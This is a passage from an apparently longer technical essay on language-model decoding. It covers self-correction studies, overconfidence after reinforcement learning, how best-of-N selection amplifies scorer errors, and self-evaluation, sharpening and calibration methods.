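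Huang and colleagues also tested a form of self-correction in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers over two rounds. Debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Some of the benefit claimed for self-correction came from poor initial prompts. In a writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. Adding them to the first prompt raised the initial score from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

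These models date from 2023, and later work is more encouraging. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) inserted artificial errors into the reasoning of several open models. The models often corrected the errors while continuing the solution, sometimes without mentioning them. But an inserted error may be easier to detect than one the model made itself, because the model might never have found the inserted one plausible.

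A model that can't correct its own solution may still rank it below a better one, and a decoder that keeps all its samples still has the first answer if a later one is worse. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, revising the four TruthfulQA answers and then checking each one raised accuracy from 59.1% to 66.3%.

### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

Most current models go through reinforcement learning, which tends to make their probabilities too extreme. Xie and colleagues explain this by comparing it with supervised training. If 70% of the training examples for a question have one answer and 30% have another, supervised training fits best when the model gives those answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. But if a reward goes to whichever answer is correct, and the first answer is correct 70% of the time, always giving the first answer maximizes the average reward. The model's probability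 for that answer moves toward 100%, although the answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

They argue that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, has a similar effect. DPO rewards widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities, even if those probabilities don't match how often each answer is right.

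Xie and colleagues tested five open models. All five distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones reasonably well but were often miscalibrated, with average expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.111 to 0.256. Another round of supervised training reduced the average ECE of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 81% to 88%. Further reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable.

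The repair depended on training the model on correct solutions it had written itself. Training it on GSM8K's original solutions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. Since the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, the results don't show how well the repair works on other subjects.

Some of the miscalibration is only an error in the scale of the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer the model ranks higher, so it would not have helped the model choose between two answers.

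Reinforcement learning can also improve self-assessment if the reward depends on it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system, rewarding them only for deciding correctly. On math problems, Qwen3-4B's score for the quality of these decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.80 without any loss of problem-solving ability. This ability helps a model decide when to decline, but it can't be used to choose between answers because the model makes the judgement before it has produced any.

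### What happens when selection gets stronger

Any imperfect score becomes more misleading as a decoder uses it to choose from more candidates. Suppose ten answers are equally good but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, because it belongs to the answer with the largest upward error. With 100 answers, it will be about 2.5 points too high.

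This alone doesn't make the chosen answers worse. If quality and the errors vary equally, are normally distributed and are independent, about half of the chosen answer's apparent advantage is real. The chosen answer still improves with more candidates, but by less than its score suggests.

Accuracy falls when the largest errors favor bad answers. Suppose 60% of samples are right, 39% are wrong in ways that the scorer detects, and 1% are wrong but get the highest scores of all. Best-of-N then returns a right answer only if the set contains at least one right answer and none of the misleading ones:

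$$\text{accuracy} = 0.99^N - 0.39^N$$

| Number of samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 94% | 85% | 53% | 1% |

Drawing a few samples helps because one of them is likely to be right, but a set of hundreds almost certainly contains a wrong answer that gets a high score.

Trained reward models fail in this way too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They also trained a small network to recognize the language model's typical answers, then lowered the reward for unusual ones. The table shows accuracy with the best number of samples and with 512.

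| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, but the penalty also worked on the other two tests. On those two, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward. Like majority voting, this favors what the model usually writes, so neither method will remove a misconception that the model often repeats.

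Choosing between a reward model and self-evaluation therefore partly means choosing which kind of error to risk. A reward model learns from other data, so it may reject a misconception that the language model repeats in every sample, but it can score unusual text too highly. With self-evaluation, the wrong answer that passes may be the one the model writes most often, so a few samples can be enough to find it. In the second worked case above, accuracy falls from 10% toward 3.6% as the decoder draws more samples and returns one that passes.

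Reward models can also make common errors, as SkyWork did when it scored replies that disclosed personal details higher. Self-evaluation may be too weak for more samples to make a difference, as it was with LLaMA 7B in the tests of RAIN.

### Does self-scoring add information?

A model's score for its own answer depends only on the question, the answer and the model's weights, so it can't contain information about the world that these lack. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that self-evaluation can still improve answers because a model may contain useful information that ordinary decoding fails to use. The paper uses the term "sharpening" for a process that shifts probability toward the answers that the model itself scores highly.

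The simplest way to score a model's answer using the model itself is to take the probability it assigns to the whole answer. Computing this probability for a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because there are so many possible sequences. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 20%. After B, the model continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%.

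Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable solution. Sampling several complete solutions and keeping the most probable of them will usually find it. If the most probable solution is also correct, this improves accuracy without any new information.

Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-Mini on competition math, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which sharpening requires.

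The decoder also has to draw enough samples for a good answer to appear. Huang and colleagues call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage, and prove that coverage limits methods that learn from sampled answers. If good answers have a total probability of 1%, a decoder needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

Sharpening can't correct an error that the score shares. In a standard formulation, the sharpened probability of an answer is

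$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the original probability, $r$ is the self-score and $\beta$ controls the strength of the change. If $r$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\beta$ is 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results. In the first example about Kazakhstan's capital, where every answer was a single token, the effect is the same as halving the temperature, which mainly benefits "Almaty". A smaller $\beta$ would eventually give "Almaty" nearly all the probability.

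Ren and colleagues' results suggest that probability is a poor guide to accuracy on questions that invite misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, choosing the most probable of PaLM 2's four answers was the least accurate of the methods they tested. Asking the model whether an answer is correct can do better, because a model can sometimes confirm a fact that it fails to produce. But if the model has learned the wrong fact, its answer probabilities and its judgement will both favor the same wrong answer.

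Correcting that error requires information from outside the model, some of which can come from labelled examples. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's whole distribution over a fixed set of possible answers instead of rescaling each score by the same function, so it can change which answer ranks first. For example, labelled questions about capitals might show that when a model is almost evenly split between a country's largest city and another city, the other city is usually correct. The adjusted distribution would then favor "Astana" as Kazakhstan's capital. Tomov and colleagues found consistent gains on tasks such as rating text and choosing whether to use a tool, but the method needs answers that fall into a manageable number of categories.

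Information from other models may also help a model judge its own output. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models estimate the chance that their answers to 100 medical questions were wrong. Capable models were not always good at this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second most capable of the leading models, after GPT-5, but its self-assessment error was 4.13, compared with GPT-5's 1.06. Gemini's error rose to 5.87 when it had the option of reflecting on its answer, and fell to 1.59 when it was told how difficult the question was for the whole group of models. However, the test favors this hint because the same difficulty estimates help determine what counts as an accurate self-assessment.

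Models that search for documents can get the outside information from the text they find. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train such models without an answer key by rewarding answers that many samples share. They warn that a wrong answer can become the majority if the model has a consistent bias or the search returns misleading pages. They therefore give more weight to answers that the retrieved text supports, which helps only if that text is correct.
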